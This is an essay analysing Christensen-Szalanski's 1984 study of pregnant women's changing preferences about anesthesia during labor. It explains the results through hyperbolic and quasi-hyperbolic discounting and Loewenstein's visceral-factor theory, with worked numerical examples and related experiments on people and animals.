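# Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study of women's preferences about anesthesia in childbirth

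## What the women were asked and what they answered

In "Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values" (*Medical Decision Making*, 1984), Jay Christensen-Szalanski followed 18 pregnant women through childbirth and recorded how they felt about avoiding pain and about avoiding anesthesia. About a month before labor, and again in early labor, the women preferred to avoid anesthesia. In active labor, when contractions are stronger and closer together, they preferred to avoid pain. A month after the birth they again preferred to avoid anesthesia. A doctor who wants to act on a patient's values may thus get different answers depending on when they ask. Christensen-Szalanski attributed the change to the way people discount future outcomes.

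### Three terms

A discount function gives the present value of an outcome according to how far off it is. Researchers can estimate a person's function by asking a series of questions. *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a paper on how people bind themselves in advance, gives the example of choosing between $30 today and $100 in a year. In the simplest case, exponential discounting, each unit of delay reduces the value by the same percentage. Someone who discounts this way keeps the same ranking of two dated rewards as their dates approach, because each passing week raises the value of both by the same proportion. Other people discount more steeply as a reward becomes imminent, and Cheung (2024) explains that they may switch from the later reward to the sooner one as its date approaches.

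Such a switch is an example of dynamic inconsistency, which means that a person ranks the same dated options differently as time passes, without new information or changed circumstances. A family that plans a picnic but stays home because it rains is not being inconsistent, since its circumstances changed. In the usual example of dynamic inconsistency, a person plans to wait for a larger reward but takes a smaller one once it is within reach. Sayman and Öncüler (2009), in *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency*, report four studies in which the opposite also occurred, with people planning to take the smaller reward and then deciding to wait.

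Preference reversal is a looser term than dynamic inconsistency. Here it means a switch over time in which of two options a person prefers, whatever the cause. (The term also names a different effect, in which people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two in *Preference reversals between intertemporal choice and pricing*.) The childbirth study reports a preference reversal. It is harder to say whether it is also a case of dynamic inconsistency, because women are in pain during active labor but not a month before their due date, and that may well count as a change in circumstances.

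### Labor and anesthesia around 1984

In the first stage of labor, contractions open the cervix, the neck of the womb. This stage begins with early (or latent) labor, when contractions are comparatively mild. Active labor follows, and then transition, the last and often most intense part before the woman begins to push.

Christensen-Szalanski's group of women changed its preference about anesthesia at the boundary between early (latent) and active labor, which seems to be psychological as well as physical. *Perinatal predictors of pain and distress during labor* reports that women who had scored high on fear of pain and helplessness before the birth were more distressed in latent labor. In active labor and transition, the women's concern for themselves and the baby and their acceptance of the pregnancy predicted pain and distress instead. The researchers suggest that basic anxieties surface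 as active labor begins and may matter more than the skills women learn in childbirth classes.

"Anesthesia" covered quite different experiences in American hospitals of the period. *Relationship of Personality Traits and Pregnancy Attitudes to Choice of Childbirth Method*, a dissertation on couples expecting a first child, describes a choice between two methods. In the "anesthetized" method, staff medicated the woman at the beginning of active labor and she slept through the birth, with her husband out of the delivery room. In the "prepared" method, both parents took classes and played an active part. The epidural was a middle option, an injection near the spinal nerves that dulls feeling in the lower body but leaves the mother awake. Some hospitals were already using it widely by the late 1970s.

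Prepared childbirth developed partly in reaction to heavy sedation. In *Education for Childbirth*, Riedmann recounts how two advocates, Karmel and Bing, brought the Lamaze method to the United States when hospitals heavily sedated women and kept husbands out. They promoted birth without medication and with the husband's support. A woman who told a researcher in the early 1980s that she wanted to avoid anesthesia could therefore have meant that she wanted to be awake, keep the feeling in her legs, use a method she had trained for, or have her husband in the room. Some of these wishes are harder to give up than others when the pain comes. In his abstract, Christensen-Szalanski does not specify which kind of anesthesia the women had in mind.

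Training for an unmedicated birth was also a poor predictor of whether a woman would have one. Patton, English and Hambleton (1985), in *Childbirth Preparation and Outcomes of Labor and Delivery in Primiparous Women*, compared 64 first-time mothers in Washington State who had taken Lamaze classes with a matched group who had not, and found no difference in the use of pain-relieving drugs or anesthesia.

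### The measurements and the results

Christensen-Szalanski measured women's attitudes toward avoiding pain and toward avoiding anesthesia at five points: about one month before labor, in early labor, in active labor, in transition, and one month after the birth. The preference he reports is which of the two mattered more to the women. A shift toward avoiding pain could mean that they came to mind pain more, anesthesia less, or both.

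The women's preferences shifted toward avoiding pain during active labor, then back toward avoiding anesthesia a month after the birth. Both shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that if preferences had not really changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty.

Of the women's earlier preferences, the one they gave before labor best predicted their preference postpartum. Their preferences during active labor and transition were unrelated to what they preferred afterwards. These results suggest that the wish to avoid pain at the height of labor is a temporary departure from a more settled view. But the women may also have remembered what they told the researcher before labor, two months earlier, and repeated it.

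The study's great strength is that it followed the same women over time. Most research on dynamic inconsistency asks people about near and distant rewards at a single sitting. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, describe a typical experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which offered people a smaller sum or a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller sum was 26 weeks away, 37 percent chose it, and when it was available immediately, 82 percent did. These answers don't show that anyone would have changed their mind as the 26 weeks ran out, because nobody was asked again. Read and colleagues explain how someone might answer this way without being inconsistent. A teenage boy who needs to buy his girlfriend a birthday present within three weeks prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, but he has no such reason to take the smaller sum when both are half a year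 away. Neither preference has to change as the months pass. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, argue that a test for dynamic inconsistency has to measure the same person again later. Christensen-Szalanski had done so forty years earlier, and he asked about a real and serious event instead of sums of money.

The study scheduled no measurement between the one a month before labor and the one in early labor, so the data would not show if a woman wavered in her last weeks of pregnancy and then returned to her earlier preference.

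In the published abstract, Christensen-Szalanski does not state what rating scale he used, how he recruited the women, how many had given birth before, how many changed their preference, or which of them received anesthesia. Later writers have supplied some of these details, but they disagree.

### How later writers retold the study

The best-known retelling is in *Out of Control* (1996), where the economist George Loewenstein used the study to argue that pain, rather than the nearness of the birth, had changed the women's minds. In his account, the women made "a non-binding decision about whether to use anesthesia during childbirth". A majority wanted to do without it, but after labor and its pain began, "most reversed their decision".

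This differs from the abstract in several ways. Attitudes vary by degree, so a woman can come to dislike the idea of anesthesia slightly less without reversing a decision, and she can accept anesthesia while still disliking it. The word "decision" also suggests that the women who reversed asked for anesthesia or received it, which the abstract does not establish. What women want can differ greatly from what they get. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* found that, in its sample, women's preferences during pregnancy did not predict whether they had an epidural, although earlier research had found that they did.

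"Majority" and "most" refer to numbers of individual women, whereas the abstract gives a preference for the group. Loewenstein places the change after the onset of labor, which is true but imprecise. According to the abstract, the women still preferred to avoid anesthesia during early labor, and their preference changed during active labor. That difference of a few hours is important to an argument about what caused the change.

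The women's answers during pregnancy were non-binding, which may have affected what they said. Read and colleagues raise this difficulty about an experiment by Ainslie and Haendel, in which 23 patients in a substance abuse program chose between a sum of money on Friday and a sum 25 percent larger on the following Monday, and could revise the choice when Friday came. If the patients knew that the first choice did not commit them, they may have given it less thought, or may have given the answer that sounded better. The same could be true of a pregnant woman who tells a researcher that she means to manage without drugs, particularly if her childbirth class has encouraged her to think so. Part of the apparent change of preference would then arise because her first answer did not reflect what she really wanted. The women's return to their first answer a month after the birth does not settle this,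 since that answer did not commit them to anything either.

Retellings of the study disagree about whether women who had given birth before also reversed their preference. Loewenstein writes that they did, as well as first-time mothers, and concludes that experience does little for a person's appreciation of future pain. Read and colleagues write that the reversal occurred "almost exclusively in first-time mothers" and that experienced mothers were largely consistent. Both statements could be literally true if one or two experienced mothers reversed, but they can't support the same conclusion. If experienced mothers were mostly consistent, the others may simply have reversed because they had not known how much labor would hurt. The small sample adds to the problem, because with 18 women in total, at least one of the two groups had nine members or fewer.

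Ortendahl (1996), in *Health and Time*, gives a third version, in which Christensen-Szalanski found lower discount rates for long delays than for short ones. Falling discount rates would explain the women's preferences, but they are not among the reported results. The abstract reports only which of two things the women preferred to avoid, and when. Calculating a discount rate also requires knowing how much of one outcome a person would trade for another at a stated delay, as in the question about $30 and $100.

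### What 18 women can establish

The published significance levels support the claim that the group of 18 women shifted in its preference, but they don't establish whether the typical woman did. Suppose, for illustration, that each woman chose one of two options, that 12 at first preferred to avoid anesthesia, and that 6 of those 12 switched to preferring it during active labor while nobody switched the other way. The majority would then prefer anesthesia, 12 to 6. A sign test, which compares the number of people who moved in each direction, gives a p-value of 0.03, even though two thirds of the women gave the same answer both times. If the women used a rating scale instead, large changes by a few of them could have moved the group average across the midpoint.

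Even an exact count of the women who switched would give only a rough estimate of the share of women in general who would. If 12 of the 18 women had switched, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share in the wider population would run from about 41 to 87 percent.

The weakest finding is probably the negative one, that preferences in active labor and transition had no relation to those held afterwards. In a sample of 18, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and a study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.4, which most psychologists would consider respectable, more often than not. Also, if nearly all the women wanted to avoid pain at the height of labor, their answers hardly differed and so could not predict anything. The positive finding is somewhat better supported, but "best predictor" only compares the preferences that Christensen-Szalanski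 measured, and the best of a small set can still be a weak predictor.

The results also depend on who the women were. Moran and von Bargen (1982), in *Attitudinal and demographic factors influencing mothers’ choice of childbirth procedures*, questioned 114 women in the last third of pregnancy and found that those who planned a prepared birth tended to be better educated and to hold less stereotyped views about raising children. A group that leans toward avoiding anesthesia may therefore not resemble expectant mothers in general, even those of its own decade. Educated women do not always start with that preference, however. In *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, which drew its sample from prenatal classes, the women with the most education, the highest incomes and the most previous births most favored an epidural. Women who want an epidural from the beginning have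 no reason to change their minds when labor becomes painful, so a study of 18 such women might have found no reversal.

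## How hyperbolic discounting explains the reversal

Christensen-Szalanski explains the reversal by timing. Loewenstein, who rejects the explanation, reports that Christensen-Szalanski had hyperbolic discounting in mind, in which the value of an outcome rises steeply as it comes near. Anesthesia relieves pain within minutes, while the benefits of going without it come later and may last much longer. A month before the birth both are far away, and a woman plans for whichever she values more. In active labor relief is within reach but the benefits are still some way off, so the value of relief has risen much more. On this account her tastes stay the same, and only her distance from the outcomes changes.

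The explanation works only if the benefits of avoiding anesthesia arrive later than the relief it would bring. Some of the reasons a woman might have had for avoiding it in the early 1980s fit this condition, such as being awake when the baby arrives or feeling proud of the birth afterwards. But if she mainly wanted to keep the feeling in her legs, or to have her husband beside her during contractions, she would get those things at the same time as the pain. Discounting would then reduce the value of both options equally, and she would have no reason to switch.

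### The two curves

Let A be the value an outcome would have if it were immediate, D the delay before it arrives, and V its value now. The formula for exponential discounting is

V = A × δ^D

where δ (delta) is the share of the value that remains after each unit of delay. If δ is 0.9 per day, something worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes tomorrow and 81 if it comes the day after. The formula for hyperbolic discounting is

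V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. This version dates from 1987, three years after the childbirth study, when the psychologist James Mazur published it. It is now the most common form of the hyperbolic curve, according to George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, did more than anyone to develop the theory.

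He compares the two curves for a reward worth 10 units if immediate, choosing δ and k so that both fall to 1 unit after a delay of 10. The hyperbolic curve drops faster at first. After a delay of 1 it is at about 5.3, while the exponential curve is at 7.9. At long delays the hyperbolic curve is higher, and after a delay of 30 it is at 0.36 while the exponential curve is at 0.01. A hyperbolic discounter is therefore very impatient about the next few hours but fairly patient about next month.

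### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman values pain relief at 60 and an unmedicated birth at 100, and her k is 0.1 per hour. She would enjoy the unmedicated birth 24 hours after relief would have been available. For comparison, the last two columns show a woman with the same values who discounts exponentially, with δ at 0.98 per hour.

| Time until relief is available | Relief (hyperbolic) | Unmedicated birth (hyperbolic) | Relief (exponential) | Unmedicated birth (exponential) |
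|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 hours (one month) | 0.82 | 1.33 | 0.000029 | 0.000030 |
| 168 hours (one week) | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| None | 60 | 29 | 60 | 61.6 |

A month ahead, the hyperbolic discounter values the unmedicated birth at 1.33 and pain relief at 0.82, so she plans to avoid anesthesia. When relief is immediate, she values it at 60 and the unmedicated birth at 29, so she prefers relief. Her preference reverses because a one-day wait reduces the value of the birth by 71 percent when it starts now, but by only 3 percent when it starts a month from now.

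For the exponential discounter, the extra day reduces the value of the unmedicated birth by the same 38 percent whenever she considers the choice. The ratio of the value of relief to that of the unmedicated birth is therefore always 60 to about 61.6, and she never switches. If she were a little more impatient, with δ at 0.97, the unmedicated birth would be worth only 48 against 60 for immediate relief, and she would want anesthesia from the beginning. Exponential discounting can produce either preference, but not a change from one to the other.

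The example requires a lot of impatience. The hyperbolic discounter switches only if an unmedicated birth worth 100 is worth less than 60 to her when it is a day away, which requires a k of more than about 0.028 per hour. Someone who discounted money that steeply would take $60 today over $100 tomorrow, and few people would. She needs much less impatience to switch if she values the two outcomes almost equally. If relief is worth 90 instead of 60, a k of 0.005 is enough. She also needs less impatience if the benefits take longer to arrive.

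Someone who can choose the values, the delay and k after the fact can make the curves fit almost any switch from avoiding anesthesia to wanting relief. A proper test would require estimating a woman's k from other choices, then predicting whether she will change her mind in labor and roughly when. Choices about money would be a poor basis for the estimate. *Valuing the Future* (Chapman and Elstein, 1995) reports two experiments in which people discounted health and money at different rates.

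### Why the women changed back

A month after the birth, the women again preferred to avoid anesthesia. This fits the discounting explanation better than a simpler one, that the women had learned how much labor hurts, because women who had learned that would presumably still want relief. The return to their earlier preference also fits what Ainslie calls impulsiveness, a temporary preference for something that is worse by the person's usual standards.

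But the formulas need an extra assumption to predict the return to the original preference. They give values only for future outcomes, and a month after the birth the labor is in the past.

The women may have answered with a future birth in mind, in which case both outcomes were far away again. If the next labor were 300 days off, the woman in the example would value relief at 0.083 and an unmedicated birth at 0.138, so she would again plan to avoid anesthesia. This explanation needs no theory of how people value the past, but it assumes the women took the question to be about a future birth.

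If the women were judging the birth they had just been through, they must have discounted past outcomes too. If value falls with distance in time in the same way for past and future outcomes, then a month after the moment of relief, that relief would count for 0.82 and the unmedicated birth, which came a day later, for 1.42. These values correctly predict that the women would prefer the unmedicated birth, but they don't favor hyperbolic over exponential discounting, because a woman who discounted the past exponentially would also prefer the larger and more recent benefit.

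Forgetting could produce the same result without any discounting. A woman who no longer remembers how bad the pain was will see less value in having relieved it. Loewenstein describes several studies of how accurately women remember the pain of childbirth, most of which asked them to mark its intensity on a scale. About half found that women remembered the pain accurately or slightly exaggerated it, and the other half found that they remembered less pain than they had felt, in some cases much less. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the women's return to their earlier preference, but how much is unknown.

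### Where the theory came from

The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who showed in 1956 that people who do not discount at a constant rate will depart from their own plans, though he did not propose a particular discount curve. Loewenstein explains that people who discount short delays proportionally more than long ones will spend now while vowing to save later, or overeat now while planning a diet. Strotz supposed, in a passage that Read and colleagues quote, that "most of us are 'born' with" discount functions of this kind.

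Earlier writers had noticed that people take precautions against their own impulses. Ainslie mentions the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, though keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper. Strotz was the first to explain such precautions by the shape of the discount curve.

Economists were slow to follow this up, and the hyperbola itself came from research on animal behavior. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that subjects who can draw on two continuing streams of reward divide their choices between them in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are. Ainslie applied this rule, known as the matching law, to a single choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. If the attraction of a reward is proportional to its immediacy, then halving the delay doubles the value, and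 the result is a hyperbola. (The 1 in Mazur's formula prevents the value from becoming infinite when the delay is zero.)

Ainslie set out the theory in "Specious Reward" (1975), which Christensen-Szalanski cites. Much of the article concerns what people do about their temporary preferences, as Ainslie recalls in his *Annotated Bibliography*. They may commit themselves in advance, for example by taking Antabuse, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Or they may make what he calls private side bets, in which a person treats each temptation as a test of how they will behave in future. A smoker who gives in today then loses both a day's abstinence and confidence that they will resist tomorrow. Side bets should be of little use in labor, because most women give birth only a few times, so asking for anesthesia could set a precedent for few later births.

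A woman in labor might do better to control her attention. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, treats pain as a temporary preference that lasts a fraction of a second. In his model, attending to the pain is briefly rewarding but leads to a moment in which nothing is rewarding, and the cycle repeats. If he is right, it makes sense to train women to concentrate on something else during contractions, as many childbirth classes do. Ainslie thought that separating the rewarding and punishing parts of a real pain was probably impossible at the time. But he argued that experimenters had already made something unpleasant out of rewards alone, though on a slower time scale. Pigeons that had to peck more and more for each portion of food came to prefer a break from the task. The discounting explanation of the childbirth study does not depend on this model of pain.

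Christensen-Szalanski also cites *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), in which the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divide a person into a farsighted planner and a doer who wants immediate gratification. In their terms, the planner decides during pregnancy to avoid anesthesia and the doer asks for it in labor. They explain the reversal as a conflict between two sets of preferences, whereas Ainslie explains it with a single hyperbolic discount curve. The women's answers are compatible with both explanations.

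### Pigeons, money and childbirth

Christensen-Szalanski published his study three years after the first direct demonstration of a temporary preference in animals. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key gave a bird 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and pecking the white key gave it 4 seconds of access after a wait 4 seconds longer. Over 320 sessions in 11 months, the researchers varied the delay before the smaller reward from almost nothing to 12 seconds and back. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird chose, so it could not get more meals by choosing the smaller, earlier reward.

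When the smaller reward was almost immediate, all six birds preferred it. As the delay to both rewards grew, all six switched to the larger one before the delay reached 8 seconds. When the researchers made the smaller reward almost immediate again, four birds went back to choosing it on nearly every trial, but the other two still chose the larger reward every time. Discounting alone does not explain why those two chose differently when they faced the same choice as at the beginning. They may have formed a habit, or learned to wait.

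Other animal experiments involved pain, as childbirth does. Ainslie cites a 1983 study by Deluty and colleagues, in which animals faced a choice between a small electric shock soon and a larger one later. The animals would press a lever that committed them to the small shock in advance, so they did not have to choose when that shock was imminent. The theory suggests that a woman who foresaw changing her mind in labor might also want to commit herself beforehand. The childbirth study provides no evidence on this, because the women's answers were not binding.

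Evidence of preference reversals in people was scarce in 1984. In a 1983 experiment with sums of money, Ainslie and Haendel found temporary preferences for smaller, earlier amounts. Ainslie notes that it made no difference whether the subjects had a substance abuse disorder or whether the money was real. In 1996 Loewenstein still wrote that many experiments had shown such reversals in animals but only a few had in people. One of the clearest was reported in Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), in which 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both came closer.

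The childbirth study was useful because it avoided two possible objections to experiments with pigeons and money. Women in labor have had months to plan, unlike pigeons waiting a few seconds for grain. They also cannot save their relief for later, while a person who accepts money today does not have to spend it today.

Most of the study's readers seem to have been researchers who measure the value of health. The economics database IDEAS lists ten works that cite the study, and most of them are about health or medical decisions, including how people value states of health and whether relatives can predict what a dying patient would want. Ainslie does not cite it in his 2012 paper, although he reviews the evidence for preference reversals in people over periods from days to decades.

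The childbirth study is a weaker test of discounting than the pigeon experiment. Ainslie and Herrnstein kept their birds at 80 percent of their normal weight throughout, so the birds were about equally hungry whether the food would come soon or later, and the researchers set the delays themselves. Christensen-Szalanski could not set the delays or hold the women's pain constant, and their pain increased as they came closer to the moment when they could have relief.

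## Whether nearness or pain changed the preference

Loewenstein rejects the discounting explanation. He reasons that if the value of relief rises as the birth approaches, at least some women should have switched to wanting anesthesia before labor began, and none did. He adds that experienced mothers switched too, which suggests that surprise at the pain was not the reason.

The study's measurements don't fully support "None did," because they didn't cover the last weeks of pregnancy. A woman who switched in those weeks would have first been measured after the switch, in early labor, when she already wanted relief. The group still preferred to avoid anesthesia in early labor, so a large number of earlier switches is unlikely, but one or two could be hidden in a group result.

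### Pain as a visceral factor

Loewenstein classes pain as a visceral factor, along with hunger, thirst, sexual desire, fear and drug craving. These feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad) and change how much a person wants other things. Pain, for example, makes painkillers more attractive. He distinguishes visceral factors from tastes, which change slowly through experience and reflection. Pain can come and go within minutes without changing a person's tastes.

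His theory consists of seven propositions, a word he chose because he considered them tentative. Four of them bear directly on childbirth:

- The stronger the pain a person feels now, the further their choices depart from what they see as their own interest (proposition 1).
- Future pain causes little departure of this kind when people make plans (proposition 2).
- People underestimate how much future pain will affect what they do (proposition 5).
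- As time passes, they forget how much past pain affected what they did (proposition 6).

The pain explanation fits all five of Christensen-Szalanski's measurements. In pregnancy and early labor, the women felt little or no pain, and relief had little appeal. In active labor and transition, they felt a great deal of pain and wanted relief. A month later the pain was gone and their earlier preference had returned. Unlike the pain explanation, the discounting explanation needs an extra assumption to account for that return.

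Loewenstein writes the value of an outcome as v(x, a, t), where x is the outcome, a is the strength of the visceral factor (here pain), and t is the delay. During labor, t fell and a rose. The women changed their preference because t fell, according to the discounting explanation, or because a rose, according to Loewenstein's.

He also objects, more generally, that hyperbolic discounting does not explain why people are so much more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about most other things, or why a smell or a glimpse can set off an impulse when the delay is unchanged. His best evidence is a series of experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who left children alone in a room where they could wait for a better treat or ring a bell and settle for a lesser one. Delay alone cannot explain why the children found it harder to wait when either treat was in view, even the better one,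 but easier when they saw a photograph of the treat.

Loewenstein and others later used the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for people's failure to foresee or recall how states such as pain affect them. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) attributes the gap to people's limited insight into how emotion alters their attention, their motivation and their interpretation of a situation. A calm person may know that labor hurts but not what it is like to want relief badly. Conversely, a woman in active labor may overestimate how long her wish for anesthesia will last.

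One experiment on the empathy gap changed people's physical state without changing the timing of the event. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people to imagine being stranded in the wilderness and to predict whether hunger or thirst would be worse. People who had just exercised were much more likely to say thirst. Read and colleagues point out that this was because ten minutes of exercise had made them thirstier, not because ten minutes had passed.

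### When the curves cross

The invented example from the previous section can be used to check Loewenstein's claim about timing. Let S be the value of relief, L the value of an unmedicated birth, and τ (tau) the number of hours between them. At D hours before relief, a hyperbolic discounter values the two equally when

S / (1 + kD) = L / (1 + k(D + τ))

Solving for D gives the moment at which she switches:

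D* = Sτ / (L − S) − 1/k

If S is 60, L is 100, τ is 24 hours and k is 0.1 per hour, D* is 36 − 10, or 26 hours. Loewenstein's reasoning is right for a woman with these values, because she would want anesthesia more than a day before she could have it, which for many women would be before labor begins.

A woman switches in the last six hours only if her impatience, k, is between about 0.028 and 0.033. If k is lower she never switches, and if it is higher she switches earlier. It would be odd if most of a group of 18 women fell in that range.

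Other values for the example further narrow the range of k that produces a switch in the last six hours. If relief is worth 90 instead of 60, the range runs only from about 0.0046 to 0.0048. Its top is 3 percent above its bottom, compared with 20 percent in the original example. Lengthening the lag between relief and the benefits of an unmedicated birth also narrows the range.

The formula requires a known delay, however, and pregnant women do not know when labor will start. Suppose relief is equally likely to become available to a woman at any moment in the next two weeks. Averaged over those moments, with k at 0.1, relief is worth 6.3 to her and an unmedicated birth 7.1, so she still plans to avoid anesthesia. When labor begins, the delay drops from an unknown number of days to hours, and she switches. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore explain why nobody switched during pregnancy.

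The nearness explanation fits early labor less well. Twelve hours before relief, the woman in the example would value relief at 27 and an unmedicated birth at 22, so she would already want anesthesia. As a group, the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study did not want it at that stage. In early labor the birth is close but the pain is still comparatively mild, so their answers then are better evidence for the pain explanation than the lack of switches during pregnancy that Loewenstein cites.

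### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Another kind of discounting escapes the objection. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an immediate outcome keeps its full value A, and a delayed one is worth

V = β × A × δ^D

where β (beta) is a fixed penalty, below 1, on everything that is not immediate. Apart from that penalty, discounting is exponential. Read and colleagues trace the function to a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak, and the economist David Laibson made it popular in the 1990s. Loewenstein himself gives a version of it on the page after his objection.

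If the exponential discounter from the earlier example, with δ at 0.98 per hour, also has a β of 0.5, then β halves the value of both relief and the unmedicated birth while both lie in the future. Their ratio stays at 60 to 61.6, so she plans to avoid anesthesia. When relief becomes immediate, β no longer reduces its value, so relief is worth 60 and the unmedicated birth 30.8. She switches to preferring anesthesia only at that moment. Any β below about 0.97 gives the same result in this example.

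A quasi-hyperbolic discounter would want to avoid anesthesia throughout pregnancy and early labor, then want it once it could immediately relieve severe pain. The pain explanation predicts the same sequence, so we cannot use the timing of the women's answers to tell which explanation is right. Loewenstein's objection counts against a smooth hyperbolic curve, but it does not rule out discounting.

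The model's weak point is the word "immediate" because, as Read and colleagues note, the model does not specify how long the present lasts. A woman might switch in early labor if relief counts as immediate whenever she could have it within the hour, but she would switch later if it has to be minutes away. A researcher who can choose the cutoff after seeing the data can make the model fit almost any timing.

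### Ainslie's replies

In *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, Ainslie (2010) concedes to Loewenstein that basic hyperbolic discounting does not predict the sudden craving that a mere reminder of a drug can provoke. But he argues that Loewenstein's theory does not explain it either, because appetites usually follow the prospect of satisfying them quite closely. When smokers see cigarettes, how much they crave one depends heavily on whether they can smoke within the next minute. Observant Orthodox Jews, who never smoke on the Sabbath, reportedly do not crave cigarettes that day. Ainslie concludes that appetite is itself a process that seeks reward and belongs inside the theory of discounting.

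This is a good argument about craving, but labor pain is different because contractions hurt whether or not anesthesia is available. A woman may think about anesthesia less, though, if she knows she cannot have it.

Ainslie also objects to the way economists combined the two theories. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting did not explain why immediate rewards should be special, and visceral arousal seemed to explain it. In the combined model, a person discounts the future steadily until an appetite or emotion takes hold, and then becomes much less patient. But arousal can occur when the reward is still some way off, and Ainslie points out that it is then unclear when to start measuring the delay. Ainslie (2015) writes that the quasi-hyperbolic function accounts only for reversals caused by visceral arousal, and that it accounts for those imperfectly.

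Much of Ainslie's dissatisfaction concerns self-control. He considers four rewards that arrive at equal intervals, each worth 10 units if immediate, with discounting steep enough that the first is now worth 1. The series is worth 2.15 under hyperbolic discounting but only 1.11 under exponential discounting. The quasi-hyperbolic penalty does not help here, since all the rewards are delayed. A hyperbolic discounter therefore gains more from Ainslie's private side bets, though these are of little use in labor.

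Ainslie accepts that arousal plays a part in some reversals, and few cases seem clearer than active labor. His replies support hyperbolic discounting better as a general theory of impulsiveness than as an explanation of this study's results.

### Whether the women learned something

A third possibility is that the women changed their minds because they found out how much labor hurt. This explanation requires neither steep discounting nor a special effect of pain on choice. If so, their switch was not dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense, just as calling off a picnic when it rains is not inconsistent.

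Read and colleagues favor the explanation that the women changed their preference because they had not known what labor is like. They read the study as showing that almost all the women who reversed were first-time mothers. If Loewenstein is right that experienced mothers reversed too, ignorance was probably not the only cause.

Even an experienced mother who reversed her preference might have been responding to new information, because labors differ. A woman whose first labor was short may learn in the middle of her second that this one will be long. Her plan may also have had an unspoken condition that she would avoid anesthesia unless the pain became too bad. Asking for relief would then be consistent with her plan, but a researcher who had recorded only "prefers to avoid anesthesia" would count it as a reversal.

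*Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* offers some evidence that women learn from labor. It reports a preference for an epidural among women with more previous births, which may reflect their memory of the pain or just greater familiarity with the procedure.

This explanation still does not account for the women's return to their original preference, unless they had forgotten some of what they learned or had concluded that they could have managed without anesthesia.

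### Experiments that followed people over time

The childbirth study cannot separate these explanations, so experiments that question the same people twice are useful, even if they aren't about childbirth. Read and colleagues ran two with shopping vouchers or small sums of money. In the first, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between amounts such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later. The researchers compared each person's earliest choice with their choice when the smaller amount was about to arrive. Of the 86 switches, 44 were toward the smaller, earlier amount and 42 were toward the larger, later one.

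In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later they had an unexpected chance to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the earlier certificate and 20 to the later one. If nearness alone made people impatient, switches toward the earlier reward should have outnumbered switches toward the later one in both experiments.

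The reasons people gave resemble the new-information explanation. One woman first chose to wait for the larger certificate, then remembered that her husband's birthday was coming up and wanted the smaller one at once. Ainslie responds to results of this kind by arguing that people learn to be patient about money but discount more steeply when the reward is physical comfort. A gift certificate is a poor substitute for pain relief, but Loewenstein would also expect no systematic reversals here, since a gift certificate arouses very little feeling.

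In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) used discomfort instead of money. Their 193 starting participants had to listen to 20 minutes of annoying noise in one of three laboratory sessions, two weeks apart. Someone who cared only about delay would put the noise off for as long as possible at every session and have no reason to change the plan. Of the 161 people whose rankings the researchers report, only 11 ranked the dates from latest to earliest, while 98 ranked them from earliest to latest because they wanted to get the noise over with.

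Changes of plan were nevertheless common, and Casari and Dragone point to uncertainty and new information as likely reasons. Of the 114 participants with data, 44 wanted to buy the right to revise their ranking later, which suggests that many expected they might change their minds. A pregnant woman who says she would rather avoid anesthesia may also want to keep the option open.

### Separating delay from pain

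To find out whether nearness matters, an experimenter would vary the delay and hold the discomfort constant. Solnick and colleagues came close to this in 1980, in an experiment that Ainslie describes as the first to show a preference reversal in people. College students listening to an irritating noise preferred a short, immediate break from it to a longer, later one. When the experimenters added 15 seconds to the wait before both breaks, the students preferred the longer one. The noise was just as irritating, so the change in delay must have caused the reversal.

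Loewenstein could accept this result, because he expects a person in discomfort to be shortsighted about relief they can have now, but not about a choice between two later times. The experimenter therefore also has to vary the discomfort while keeping the delay the same.

Read and van Leeuwen did something similar with hunger in 1998. They asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again just before eating. They report the results separately for people who were hungry both times and people who were full both times.

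| | Chose junk food a week ahead | Chose junk food just before eating | Switched to junk food | Switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry both times (50 people) | 39 | 46 | 9 | 2 |
| Full both times (50 people) | 13 | 35 | 23 | 1 |

Hunger clearly mattered, since hungry people chose more junk food both in advance and when they were about to eat. But people who were full both times also moved strongly toward junk food when they were about to eat, and a change in hunger cannot explain that. The experiment does not show whether nearness has an effect of its own or, as Read and colleagues suggest, the chance to eat the food at once aroused a desire for it.

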